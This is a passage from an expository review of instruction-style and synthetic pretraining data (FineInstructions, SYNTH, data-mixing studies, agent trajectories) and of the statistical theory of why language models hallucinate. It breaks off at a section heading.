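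Runs at other model sizes mostly support the same conclusion. On the larger collection, a FineInstructions model with 300 million parameters scored 31.9 on MixEval, only 1.1 points below the one with 1.8 billion, even though the bigger model can store many more facts. Size made more difference at the next step, to 7 billion parameters, which raised the score by another 9.6 points.

The advantage on open requests shrank as models grew. Models trained on FineInstructions won 65.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons against models trained on the original pages at 300 million parameters, 63.6% at 1.8 billion and 59.0% at 7 billion. On MT-Bench-101, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the original pages scored slightly higher, 4.4 to 4.3. The study tested no larger models, so it is unclear whether the advantage would persist in models the size of commercial assistants.

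### Long answers by default

Patel and colleagues acknowledge several side effects. One is that their model is probably worse at predicting ordinary text than a model with standard pretraining would be. This is to be expected, since a model trained only on requests and answers gets no practice at predicting how a news story or a forum argument continues. They did not report perplexity, the usual measure of this ability, which is e raised to the average loss per token (lower is better).

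The model also "consistently produces long-form answers" and gives a low probability to short ones, including the bare options of a multiple-choice test. This is unsurprising, since most answers in the training data are excerpts from web pages, where single-word answers to questions are rare. A model can learn from its corpus how long an answer should be, as well as that a question should be answered. When asked who appoints the chair of the US Federal Reserve, such a model may give a low probability to "The president" as a complete reply, even if it would name the president in the first line of a paragraph.

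This habit makes some standard tests misleading. Many benchmarks for base models compare the probabilities of a few short answers, which would understate this model's knowledge. Patel and colleagues therefore recommend extracting the answer from the model's reply or having another model judge it. Their reason is sound, but all their tests then reward the skill the corpus was designed to teach. The habit also means that users may get several sentences in reply to a simple question, and each sentence can contain a mistake.

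### How SYNTH expands Wikipedia articles

FineInstructions rewrites web text, so models trained on it still draw on a huge range of sources. The AI company Pleias and several European universities took a narrower approach with SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens described in *It's All Training* (2026). Training on SYNTH combines pretraining, mid-training and post-training in a single stage, with no separate instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

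The corpus starts from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. About 50,000 are "vital articles", which Wikipedia's editors selected as the most important, and the others cover law, medicine and chemistry. The SYNTH team used every section of the 10,000 most important articles but only the opening summary of the other vital articles. It also used 3,727 pages from Wikibooks, mostly recipes. The source text totals only about 80 million tokens.

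A version of Google's Gemma-3-12B, which the team tuned on examples from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes about 100 queries for each section. Before each query, a program randomly chooses features such as the question's complexity, the kind of user and the language. The team added this step because prompting one large model repeatedly had produced queries that were too similar. About a fifth of the queries call for a correction, hedge or refusal, which matters for what the models do when they lack an answer.

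A second model receives the query, the section it came from and the most closely related paragraph from elsewhere in the source articles. It writes a reasoning trace, a series of steps leading to the answer, and then the answer. The traces use a compact notation with symbols for logical steps and for how certain a claim is. Pleias explains in *SYNTH* (2025), its announcement of the corpus, that the generators can see information that the trained model will not, but write as if they did not already know the answer.

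Other parts of the corpus contain arithmetic, creative writing, editing, multiple-choice questions, conversations, and questions supplied with up to ten passages. About 20% of the corpus is in languages other than English. Pleias left out code because it would have delayed the release.

The main model, Baguettotron-600M, has 594 million parameters and was trained on 158 billion tokens, about two passes through the corpus. The team also trained smaller models and a 13-billion-parameter model that uses about 1 billion parameters for each token.

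### Twins trained on web data

To test whether the corpus was responsible for the results, the SYNTH team trained two more 600-million-parameter models with the same architecture, tokenizer and number of training steps. One was trained on about 17 passes through English Wikipedia, and the other on slightly more than one pass through FinePDFs-Edu, a collection of educational PDF documents from the web.

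Neither model produced valid multiple-choice answers after pretraining. The team then tuned both on nearly 100,000 conversations and 40,000 multiple-choice questions, which added about 0.2% to the training compute. The table gives average scores over 22 multiple-choice tests and 8 tests with open-ended questions.

| Pretraining data | Later tuning | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
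| English Wikipedia | Yes | 26.1 | 10.2 |
| FinePDFs-Edu | Yes | 25.1 | 13.5 |
| SYNTH | No | 42.2 | 24.3 |

Patel and colleagues tested their models directly after pretraining, so ordinary instruction tuning might have closed part of the gap between original pages and FineInstructions. In the SYNTH comparison, the web-trained models received instruction tuning and still trailed by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice questions and 11 to 14 on open questions. *It's All Training* concludes that SYNTH's advantage does not come only from its format.

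The result for open questions supports that conclusion better than the result for multiple choice. On multiple choice, both web-trained models did little better than guessing, so their scores show that they could not do the tests but give little evidence about which facts they had learned. On open questions, where a model must produce the answer itself, the Wikipedia model scored 10.2. It was trained on the encyclopedia many times over, presumably including nearly all the articles behind SYNTH, yet it answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as the model trained on SYNTH.

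The Wikipedia model also had to spread its limited capacity over the entire encyclopedia, while SYNTH covers a small selection of important topics. Test questions tend to be about such topics, and *It's All Training* acknowledges that the selection aligns closely with standard benchmarks. The SYNTH team added the articles on law, medicine and chemistry to fill gaps they found in their own evaluations. Training a third, otherwise identical model on the plain text of the selected articles would show how much of the gain comes from the questions and answers and how much from the choice of topics.

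### Removing the reasoning traces

SYNTH's answers come with reasoning traces, which might explain its advantage over web text. To test this, the team retrained the 600-million-parameter model without the traces, keeping the queries, answers and number of training tokens the same.

| Test | With traces | Without traces |
|---|---|---|
| 22 multiple-choice tests, average | 42.2 | 41.8 |
| 8 open-question tests, average | 24.3 | 22.0 |
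| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 42.6 | 33.5 |
| NuclearQA (nuclear science) | 45.0 | 35.0 |
| ConflictQA (reasoning from supplied text) | 38.5 | 42.4 |
| TriviaQA | 24.0 | 25.3 |

Without traces, the model still led the tuned web models by about 16 points on multiple choice and 8 to 12 on open questions. Most of SYNTH's advantage must therefore come from something other than the traces, such as the question-answer format, the repetition of each fact in different wording, or the selection of articles.

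The reasoning traces had almost no effect on factual recall, with an average difference of half a point across five tests. All of the net gain on open questions came from TruthfulQA and NuclearQA. Reasoning traces may help a model check a tempting answer or combine several facts, but the evidence is weak because the team trained each version only once and reported no margins of error for these scores.

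### Tests that match the training format

Both projects tested their models in a format close to the training data. The SYNTH models received questions in a chat template with the start of a reasoning trace already filled in, as in training. The SYNTH corpus also includes many multiple-choice exercises. To create the models that generated it, the team sent Gemini more requests for multiple-choice examples than for any other kind.

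An independent test by Niklaus and colleagues gave a very different result. They trained models on existing corpora, using the same set-up and benchmarks as in their comparison of rewriting prompts. SYNTH scored 10.03, closer to the 8.83 of FineWeb's lowest-rated pages than to the 13.77 of the web corpus DCLM.

These benchmarks use a cloze format, in which a model completes a text directly. This probably disadvantages a SYNTH model, which has learned to write a reasoning trace first. The training run was also much shorter than Baguettotron's. But reasoning traces may not fully explain the result, because Cosmopedia, an older corpus of synthetic textbooks, scored only slightly higher at 10.33. Both corpora consist entirely of generated text, and Niklaus and colleagues had found that adding original web pages to rewritten FAQ pages improved results.

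Both kinds of test favor some corpora over others. Chat-style tests measure how well a model helps users who ask it questions, which is what the developers of both corpora wanted. Cloze tests measure how well it predicts the continuation of a text, and a corpus without ordinary documents offers little practice at that. SYNTH's contrasting scores are therefore compatible, but they rule out the claim that it is simply better for pretraining than filtered web text.

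### Help from stronger models

The trained models also benefit indirectly from the stronger models that generated their data. For FineInstructions, this benefit is probably limited because at least 80% of each answer comes from a human-written page. The generators still pair requests with excerpts, which they learned to do from Llama-3.3 70B.

SYNTH depends more on its generators. They write every answer and reasoning trace in their own words, although a Wikipedia passage supplies the facts for most questions. The team trained them on about 81,000 replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, or 133 million tokens. The web-trained twins had no access to this text, so their comparison with Baguettotron changes the format of the data and also adds writing by models that had learned from a much stronger one. Having the same generators rewrite the articles as ordinary prose would separate these effects. Niklaus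 and colleagues found that larger generators rarely produced more useful training data, which makes it less likely that the generators' own knowledge explains the gains. However, they rewrote web pages and did not train on reasoning traces.

Generating the corpus also makes the comparison less equal in compute, because the SYNTH team matched only the compute used for training. Pretraining Baguettotron-600M took 843 hours of GPU time, and its share of generating SYNTH took another 1,536. The total of 2,379 hours is well over twice that of either web-trained model, even without counting the use of Gemini. This share falls as more models are trained on the corpus, but a developer training only one model could have used the extra hours for a longer run on web text.

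### Small models with narrow experience

A small model has room for only so much knowledge, which favours a corpus that contains little beyond what the tests require. A larger model has room for both web text and exercises. Pleias writes in *SYNTH* that fully synthetic training "will not (yet?) realistically build a 'gpt-5 at home'". *It's All Training* adds that larger models would need a new pipeline with harder exercises, including code and long tasks.

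SYNTH's choice of articles also limits what its models know. They trail badly on tests where broad web knowledge helps, such as ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. The team can extend the corpus to a new field with fairly little extra data, but it has to know in advance which fields users will ask about. After further training on about 460 million tokens generated from telecommunications articles and standards, the 600-million-parameter model improved from 41.6% to 56.7% on a telecommunications test.

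The same limit applies to behaviour. The original Baguettotron never made tool calls (formatted requests to other programs) because its corpus contained no examples of them. After the team trained it on 1.5 billion more tokens, 70% from tool-calling examples and the rest from general SYNTH text, it scored 53.1% on a tool-calling test.

Web text is less orderly than instructions and answers, but it contains demonstrations of many tasks that nobody planned to teach, as OpenAI observed of GPT-2's training data. *It's All Training* acknowledges that without web data, developers have to design a wide range of behaviours themselves, including refusal.

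## How much instruction data, of which kind, and at what stage

Cheng and colleagues added about 10 billion tokens of synthetic pairs to 100 billion tokens of web text, and Patel and colleagues trained only on pairs. Other studies have varied only the share of such data. One recommends about 80% instruction data, and another about 30% question-answer text. Most of the difference probably comes from what the researchers measured and how much training their models had already had.

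### From no instruction data to nothing else

For *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training*, Kodama and Oda (2026) collected about 130 million instruction-response pairs in English and Japanese, or 92 to 95 billion tokens depending on the tokenizer. The pairs cover code, maths, reasoning and a "general" category for everything else. Kodama and Oda mixed them with ordinary text in varying proportions and mid-trained four small base models for 25,000 steps on each mixture. They computed the loss on both instructions and responses.

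| Base model | Parameters | Earlier pretraining | Main languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| llm-jp-3 | 1.8B | 2.1 trillion tokens | English and Japanese about equally |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | 18 trillion | Probably English and Chinese |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.2B | Up to 9 trillion | Probably English |
| In-house model | 1.3B | 15.6 trillion | English (91%) |

Every model then received the same instruction tuning on about a million examples, in three separate runs with different random seeds. The main test was MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests, each with a follow-up. GPT-4o graded the replies out of 10.

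Scores rose most as the share of instruction data increased from 0% to 20%, and levelled off between 80% and 100%, both before and after the later tuning. Kodama and Oda conclude that about 80% is enough for nearly the best result, but the best share varied by model, and llm-jp-3 did best at about 60%.

The mixture of document types described in the first section may explain the early jump. In an invented example, a request format appears in every instruction document and in 1% of ordinary documents, where no answer follows. With 20% instruction data, an ideal predictor would answer 96% of prompts in that format, and with 80% it would answer more than 99%. Most of the improvement beyond 20% would then have to come from better answers rather than more frequent ones.

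### A large share of a short stage

The batch sizes and text lengths in the study imply that mid-training covered about 105 billion tokens for llm-jp-3 and 210 billion for the other models. If 80% of that was instruction data, it made up only about 4% of all the text llm-jp-3 had trained on, and about 1% for Qwen2.5. The pairs replaced ordinary text of a kind the models had already trained on in huge quantities, so losing some of it probably did little harm, whereas a model trained from scratch on pairs alone would have no earlier training on ordinary text.

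The tests would also have missed much of any loss in performance. Kodama and Oda used MT-Bench, coding problems and school maths problems, all of which give the model a task to carry out. They did not test how well it predicts ordinary continuations of text, where models trained on corpora full of questions and answers tend to do less well.

Extending the stage to 100,000 steps raised llm-jp-3's English score after tuning only from 5.18 to 5.34, with standard deviations of about 0.15. At 60% instruction data, the longer run had to repeat each pair two or three times, which may explain the small gain. A 13-billion-parameter version scored 6.58 after the same number of steps. Kodama and Oda say this confirms that instruction data also helps larger models, but they trained no 13-billion-parameter model on ordinary text alone for comparison. Their results on the best share of instruction data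 therefore apply only to models with one to two billion parameters.

### Why a single category does worse

Kodama and Oda next varied the categories within the instruction data. The table gives English MT-Bench scores after the later tuning, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Instruction data | llm-jp-3 | Qwen2.5 | In-house model | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5.07 (0.08) | 5.50 (0.13) | 4.60 (0.11) | 4.72 (0.13) |
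| Half reasoning, rest equal | 5.12 (0.13) | 5.54 (0.12) | 4.51 (0.07) | 4.98 (0.10) |
| Reasoning only | 4.90 (0.09) | 5.19 (0.13) | 4.49 (0.09) | 4.82 (0.12) |
| Code only | 4.77 (0.06) | 4.56 (0.09) | 4.04 (0.11) | 4.32 (0.07) |
| Maths only | 4.61 (0.20) | 4.29 (0.12) | 3.97 (0.13) | 4.45 (0.12) |
| General only | 4.34 (0.07) | 4.89 (0.15) | 3.79 (0.10) | 4.12 (0.09) |

Across both languages, training on a single category of instruction data did worse than training on equal shares of all categories in 29 of 32 comparisons. The three exceptions all involved reasoning data. Sets with half reasoning data beat equal shares in seven of eight comparisons, but only four of the differences were statistically significant. Many differences between the mixed sets were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

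General data alone gave the lowest score for three of the four models, even though MT-Bench consists largely of general requests. This may be because about 95% of the English tokens in this category come from FLAN, the collection of academic tasks, few of which resemble what people ask an assistant. Many need only a word or a phrase as an answer. A developer who wants a "general" mixture therefore needs to check what the datasets contain.

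### English and Japanese

More Japanese instruction data improved the Japanese scores of all four models. On the English test, the three models pretrained mainly on languages other than Japanese improved somewhat when 20% to 60% of the instruction data was Japanese, then got worse as the share approached 100%. The English score of llm-jp-3 held up even at 100%, probably because its pretraining data contained equal amounts of Japanese and English.

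The next table shows how average MT-Bench scores changed when the instruction data was in only one language, compared with a roughly equal mixture.

| Base model | English test, English data only | English test, Japanese data only | Japanese test, English data only | Japanese test, Japanese data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llm-jp-3 | −0.40 | −0.06 | −0.72 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.37 | −0.34 | −1.59 | +0.06 |
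| In-house model | −0.65 | −0.34 | −1.18 | +0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.33 | −0.28 | −1.00 | +0.08 |

English-only data lowered the English score of every model, and by more than Japanese-only data did. Kodama and Oda suggest that the models transfer skills learned in Japanese to English. The content of the data could also explain the result. Datasets labelled as multi-turn dialogues supply about 60% of the Japanese tokens, and no large English dataset in the collection has that label. A model trained on the English data alone may have had too little practice with the follow-up requests in MT-Bench. Training on the same pairs in both languages would separate the effect of language from the effect of content.

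Kodama and Oda also conclude that English reasoning needs English instruction data, because Japanese-only data lowered English reasoning scores by 0.5 to 1.0. But English-only data also lowered them, and by more in llm-jp-3. MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category, so these results are weak evidence about reasoning.

### What later tuning can still change

A developer might leave a skill out of mid-training and hope to add it through later tuning. Kodama and Oda measured how much that tuning raised each score. The table shows the tuned models' English MT-Bench scores, with the relative gain from tuning in brackets.

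| Mid-training data | Coding | Maths | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 2.82 (+135%) | 2.25 (+104%) | 3.39 (+161%) |
| Equal shares of instruction data | 4.65 (+17%) | 4.29 (+24%) | 4.01 (+26%) |
| No code | 4.25 (+20%) | 4.46 (+19%) | 4.18 (+55%) |
| No maths | 4.82 (+19%) | 3.86 (+13%) | 4.01 (+20%) |
| No reasoning | 4.52 (+3%) | 4.16 (+33%) | 3.42 (+26%) |

Tuning more than doubled the scores of the models trained only on ordinary text, but they still scored far lower than the models given equal shares of instruction data. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they solved 8%, compared with 37% for the latter. This gap does not show that pairs work better earlier, because the later tuning used only about 0.4 billion response tokens, a tiny fraction of the instruction data in mid-training.

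Kodama and Oda conclude that coding ability is largely settled during mid-training, while maths and reasoning keep improving afterwards. Coding still improved with tuning, but by less. Averaged over their 13 instruction mixtures, English coding scores rose by 18%, maths by 30% and reasoning by 27%. When they repeated the experiment on llm-jp-3 with a more balanced tuning set, coding scores changed by −12% to +24% and maths scores by −6% to +43%, so the two ranges overlap considerably.

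GSM8K is an exception to the pattern for maths, since tuning barely changed the scores of most models that had seen maths pairs. Kodama and Oda point out that their instruction data already included GSM8K's training questions. The apparent benefit of tuning therefore depends partly on which exercises the developer used in an earlier stage.

### Shares that lower the loss on ordinary text

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) recommend much smaller shares. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch on unfiltered web pages mixed with one of three kinds of synthetic text: clearly worded rewrites of web pages, conversational question-answer versions of them, or newly written textbook chapters. They judged each model by its loss on other documents, mostly from the Pile.

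To predict the results of longer runs, they fitted a scaling law to models with 1 billion parameters:

L(D) = B / D^β + E

L is the loss, D is the number of training tokens, and B, β and E are constants for each mixture. The first term shrinks as D grows, and E is the loss that remains however much data is used for training. Laws fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the losses at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%.

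The formula shows how a mixture can start worse and finish better. If two mixtures have the same β, their losses are equal when

D = ((B₁ − B₂) / (E₂ − E₁))^(1/β).

As an invented example, suppose β is 0.3 and D is measured in billions of tokens. Suppose also that web text has B = 1.00 and E = 2.60, while a mixture with textbooks has B = 1.25 and E = 2.50. Web text then gives the lower loss up to about 21 billion tokens, and the mixture does after that. Kang and colleagues observed something similar with a mixture that was one-third synthetic textbooks, which overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens.

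Kang and colleagues found that training only on rephrased or question-answer text was no better than training on web pages, and that using only textbooks was clearly worse. But in larger runs, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web pages reached a given loss five to ten times faster than web pages alone. They then trained about 400 more models, with up to 1 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens, to find the best mixing proportions.

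| Synthetic text | Best share in smaller runs | Best share in larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rewrites | About 30% | About 30% |
| Question-answer text | About 50% | About 30% |
| Textbooks | Often below 5% | Higher, but mostly below the other two |

The 30% figure is approximate because these runs used 20% and 50% but nothing in between. Kang and colleagues also found that larger models benefited less from a high synthetic share, but their forecasts for models of up to 400 billion parameters are based on experiments with far smaller ones.

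### Why the best shares differ

Each measure favours training text that resembles it, as with the chat-style and cloze tests of SYNTH. Loss on ordinary documents favours web pages, and MT-Bench favours instruction data. Kang and colleagues did not test whether the models answered questions well, and they acknowledge that low loss is not the final goal.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report by the Russian technology company Yandex on a model it trained from scratch, suggests caution in using loss to compare models. When Yandex ranked models by their loss on held-out training documents, the ranking agreed only 42% with a ranking by average benchmark score. Agreement rose to between 87% and 94% when Yandex measured loss on selected web pages, code or benchmark text. Kang and colleagues measured loss on varied documents from outside their training corpus, which may be a better guide,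 but the mixture with the lowest loss still might not produce the best assistant.

The models also differed in how much earlier training they had. Those in Kang and colleagues' search started from scratch and saw at most 50 billion tokens, so replacing web text with synthetic data reduced their basic training in language and knowledge. Kodama and Oda's models had already seen trillions of tokens. The two recommendations are therefore compatible, because the 30% applies to all the text in a fairly short pretraining run and the 80% to a brief stage after a very long one.

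Experiments with computer code show even more clearly that the best share depends on which ability is measured. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained 470-million-parameter models from scratch on 200 billion tokens, with between 0% and 100% code. Scores for reasoning in ordinary language peaked at 25% code, where they were 3.4% higher than without code. Factual knowledge scores were highest with no code, falling by 3.4% at 25% code and by 31% at 75%. Programming scores kept rising up to 100% code.

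### Code in the final phase of pretraining

Aryabumi and colleagues also tested code in a final training phase of 40 billion tokens, in which they raised the share of high-quality text, maths and instruction data. They compared the model before this phase with the model after it, once with 20% code in the phase and once with none.

When the final phase included code, it raised reasoning scores by 3.6% and factual knowledge by 10.1%. Without code, it raised knowledge by only 3.1% and did not improve reasoning. A judge model also compared replies to 200 everyday, non-programming requests. The model trained with code in the final phase won 52.3% of comparisons against the model before that phase, and the one trained without code won 48.2%. The researchers count both as improvements, presumably because the judge could declare a tie.

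The 4.1-point gap is only about eight requests, so it is weak evidence that code improves everyday answers. The requests also came from the Dolly dataset, which was part of the final phase, so both models may have been trained on some of the test questions. That would inflate their advantage over the earlier model, but it would not explain the difference between the two. Both versions of the final phase contained instruction data, so we can't tell from this experiment how much that data contributed.

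### Reasoning and agent data late in pretraining

Developers increasingly want models to act as agents, which carry out long tasks by using other programs. Developers train them on trajectories, step-by-step records of a model's actions and their results. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* tests whether trajectories belong in pretraining.

The Yandex model has 80 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. After 17.5 trillion tokens of general pretraining and two stages that taught it to handle longer texts, Yandex trained it on a further 280 billion tokens of reasoning and agent data. To measure the effect of this last stage, Yandex applied the same fine-tuning to the versions from before and after it. The table gives the percentage of tasks each fine-tuned version solved at the first attempt.

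| Test | Without the last stage | With the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calls to other programs) | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| Tau2 (dialogues with users and services) | 69.1 | 73.8 |
| VitaBench (everyday services) | 15.7 | 23.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 31.0 | 54.2 |

These gains come from the whole stage, including its reasoning data. In a narrower comparison, a version trained on reasoning data without tool use did much worse than a Qwen base model on most agent tests, even after both had the same fine-tuning. Adding trajectories during pretraining greatly narrowed the gap. Yandex reports few figures for this, but about 1 billion tokens of search trajectories raised the score on one search test by about 3 points. Reinforcement learning also went more smoothly and reached a higher level in the model pretrained on agent data.

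*Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports a similar result for a small model. After brief fine-tuning, the version with agent data in mid-training gained over 6% on SWE-bench Verified and 4% on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. Maths scores kept improving when tool-use data exceeded the standard amount, but the larger amount was less suitable overall.

Neither comparison fully separates timing from quantity, because the models pretrained on trajectories were also trained on more of them in total. A stricter test would move the same trajectories from pretraining into fine-tuning. There are still reasons to expect some benefit from introducing them early. *SPT* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning can lead a model to memorise the pattern of a particular interface, and that the results of reinforcement learning depend on the model it starts from.

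*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* compares when to introduce reasoning data. Mixing reasoning examples into general pretraining helped, but saving the same data for a separate stage at the end helped substantially more. Yandex suggests that a model benefits more from difficult examples once it has acquired general abilities.

Agent data also works better alongside other kinds of text. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on agent data alone made a model worse at interacting with its tools, while adding general instruction data gave much better results. Mixing the two throughout fine-tuning worked better than putting the general data first. This fits the earlier finding that instruction data from a single category usually lowers scores, even on a broad test.

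### When a good mixture stops working

Researchers usually look for a good mixture in short training runs, but the result may not hold in a longer one. Yandex continued training an existing model to test ways of teaching it facts from encyclopedia pages. A model trained on repeated copies of the pages scored 59.5% on questions about them. Replacing the pages with question-answer pairs added only 0.1 points to that score. Combining the pages with the pairs added 3.2 points, and combining pages, pairs and rewrites added 6.9.

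When Yandex used these methods in much longer pretraining runs, the expected improvement in factual knowledge did not appear, and some scores were lower than in the short runs. Yandex attributes this to each useful fact making up a smaller share of the much larger corpus. Training on the corpus more times did not solve the problem. Yandex then produced questions and rewrites for about 30% of its much broader collection of factual web pages, and the score on its harder factual test rose by about 3 points in a short run. In a longer run that combined this with other improvements to the corpus, the score rose by about 5 points.

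## Why a corpus of answers can teach answering without knowing

Most of the tests described so far measure how often a model gives a good answer. They show little about how it responds to a question whose answer it never learned. There are two separate arguments for expecting it to often make one up. The first is statistical: pretraining leads to false statements about rare facts even if every sentence in the corpus is true. The second is that a model learns how often to decline a question from the replies in its corpus, and corpora of generated questions and answers contain very few replies that decline to answer. The statistical argument applies to any corpus, while the second applies most strongly to an instruction-rich one.

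### From judging statements to writing them

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain hallucinations by comparing writing with a simpler task, which is telling valid statements from errors. In their imagined test, half the items are valid statements from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from all plausible errors. Any language model can serve as the judge. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

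err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ.

The left side is the probability that the model writes an error. On the right, err_test is the share of test items it misjudges, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration.

The proof covers two kinds of misjudgement. The first is an error that the model judges valid. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model must have given it a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the rate of false statements. The second is a valid statement that the model judges to be an error because its probability is at most 1/|E|. Suppose such statements make up 10% of training text. A calibrated model then also produces low-probability statements about 10% of the time. There are no more than |V| valid statements of this kind, so they can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, and the rest of the low-probability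 output must be false.

The same formula works for questions, with |V| as the largest number of valid replies to any question and |E| as the smallest number of wrong ones. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, a model might give each of 365 dates an equal probability. That probability is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error, including the right one, which makes up half the test. There are two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the true rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

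### What the bound assumes

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors. This makes the result stronger, because a model trained on real text, with its mistakes and half-truths, would probably do worse. The bound is useful only when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. For a true-or-false question, |V|/|E| is at least 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, so they prove a separate result for multiple choice.

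The argument depends most on the assumption about calibration. The quantity δ is the difference between the share of training statements to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold and the share of the model's own statements that pass the same threshold. This is a weak kind of calibration, since even a model that assigns every possible text the same probability has a δ of zero.

Pretraining should make δ small. If the shares differed, the loss could be lowered by multiplying the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by some constant and rescaling the total to 1. Training would therefore make this change in any network flexible enough to allow it. Kalai and colleagues also cite OpenAI's published results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

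Some models never make errors but fail this condition. A model that always writes "I don't know" gives that reply far more probability than it has in ordinary text. A model that only recites training documents gives no probability to new documents from the same source. A perfect copy of an error-free training distribution would be calibrated and make no errors, but it would require a prohibitive amount of data. The theorem is therefore about models that fit the general distribution of text well after seeing a limited part of it.

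### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A person who has seen many English plurals can usually form a new one, but seeing many birthdays is no help in working out another. Kalai and colleagues model such facts by letting chance pick the correct answer to each question, independently of all the others. The training data are N questions with replies, and each reply is either the correct answer or an abstention. A question is a singleton if the data answer it exactly once, and the singleton rate s is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method then produces a model with

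err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The singleton rate estimates how much is missing from the data. Suppose someone reads 1,000 mentions of birthdays, 200 of which are about people who come up only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, there is about a 20% chance that the next mention is about someone new. Neither the reader nor a model trained on the same text has any information about that person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

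The theorem guarantees errors on birthdays that the data never gave, which need not include the ones given once. The 20% is a share of questions, asked as often as they come up in the training data, rather than a share of people. The guarantee is also weaker for small collections. The correction terms lower the guaranteed rate from 20% to about 8% with a million training examples, and to about 18% with 100 million, before any allowance for δ.

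The theorem also gives an upper limit by showing that some calibrated method has an error rate of about s, so the lower bound cannot be much higher. The theorem extends Kalai and Vempala's earlier work in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which did not cover questions or abstentions.

Synthetic data complicate the use of the singleton rate because the theorem assumes that training examples are independent. SYNTH contains so many queries about each section of an article that few of its facts can be singletons. But rewriting the articles only helps a model learn the facts in them, and doesn't supply the birthdays or other facts they omit.

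Language models also give false answers about facts that are not rare. Writers usually mention a book or an article several times, yet models are well known for inventing references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the research published in *Nature*, suggests that this happens because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Models can miscount letters too. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although nothing about the word is rare or arbitrary. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

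### How often a fitted model declines

In the theorem's model of facts, the training text answers each question c correctly with probability α(c) and abstains with probability 1 − α(c). As explained in the first section, the loss on a repeated prompt is smallest when the model gives each reply the probability it has in the corpus. To minimize the loss, the model must therefore abstain on question c with probability 1 − α(c).

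For a question that is not in the training data, the network has to rely on similar ones. Suppose it can't tell the questions in a group G apart, and μ(c) is the frequency of question c. The loss is then smallest when

P(abstain | G) = Σ μ(c) × (1 − α(c)) / Σ μ(c),

where both sums cover the questions in G. The fitted model declines a new question as often as the corpus declines similar ones.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 questions about the birthdays of little-known people. Writers answer 950 of them with a date and 50 with "I don't know." Asked for the birthday of another little-known person, a model trained on this corpus says "I don't know" 5% of the time and otherwise gives a date, which is almost always wrong, so 94.7% of its replies are false. That figure would be 99.7% if writers had given dates for all the questions, and 49.9% if they had given dates for half.

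This is why Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that an error-free corpus with added abstentions would resolve most hallucinations. The abstentions lower the bound, because the singleton rate counts only questions answered in the data. But as long as writers answer some questions of a given kind, a calibrated model will also answer some of them, including ones it has no information about.

The way a program picks tokens can eliminate even the 5% of answers that say "I don't know". If the dates in the example begin with the name of a month, each month has a probability of about 8%, while the "I" of "I don't know" has 5%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would then name a month every time. If the answers that give a date all begin with "She was born on", that opening has a probability of 95%, and once the model has written it, only a date fits.

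### Whose ignorance the reply reports

When a writer says "I don't know", the statement describes only what that writer knows. Suppose someone on a forum asks when a former mayor was born and the only reply is "I don't know", while an obituary elsewhere in the corpus gives the date. A model trained on both texts may be able to produce the date, but the thread teaches it to answer such questions with "I don't know". Now suppose someone asks another user when her grandmother was born, and she gives the correct date, which she has good reason to be sure of. This exchange teaches the model to answer questions about grandmothers' birthdays, even though it has no information about most grandmothers.

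Copying writers' abstentions therefore gives a model the wrong rule. A model needs to abstain when its own parameters lack the answer, and documents written before it existed can't show what those parameters lack. Gaps in the model's information do overlap with gaps in writers' knowledge, because both are more common on obscure subjects. A model could learn from human text that questions about obscure subjects often get hesitant replies. It might then hesitate in roughly the right places, but it would be responding to the subject's obscurity rather than to gaps in its own information, and it would make mistakes wherever its information differs from a typical writer's.

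Even ordinary web text may contain too few hesitant replies to teach a model much about admitting ignorance. *Paper close reading*, a 2026 blog post on the abstract and introduction of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offers a simpler explanation of why models invent birthdays. In pretraining text, "The birthday of" and a person's name are usually followed by a date and hardly ever by "I don't know", because people who don't know a birthday rarely start a sentence that way.

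### Questions that drop out of the corpus

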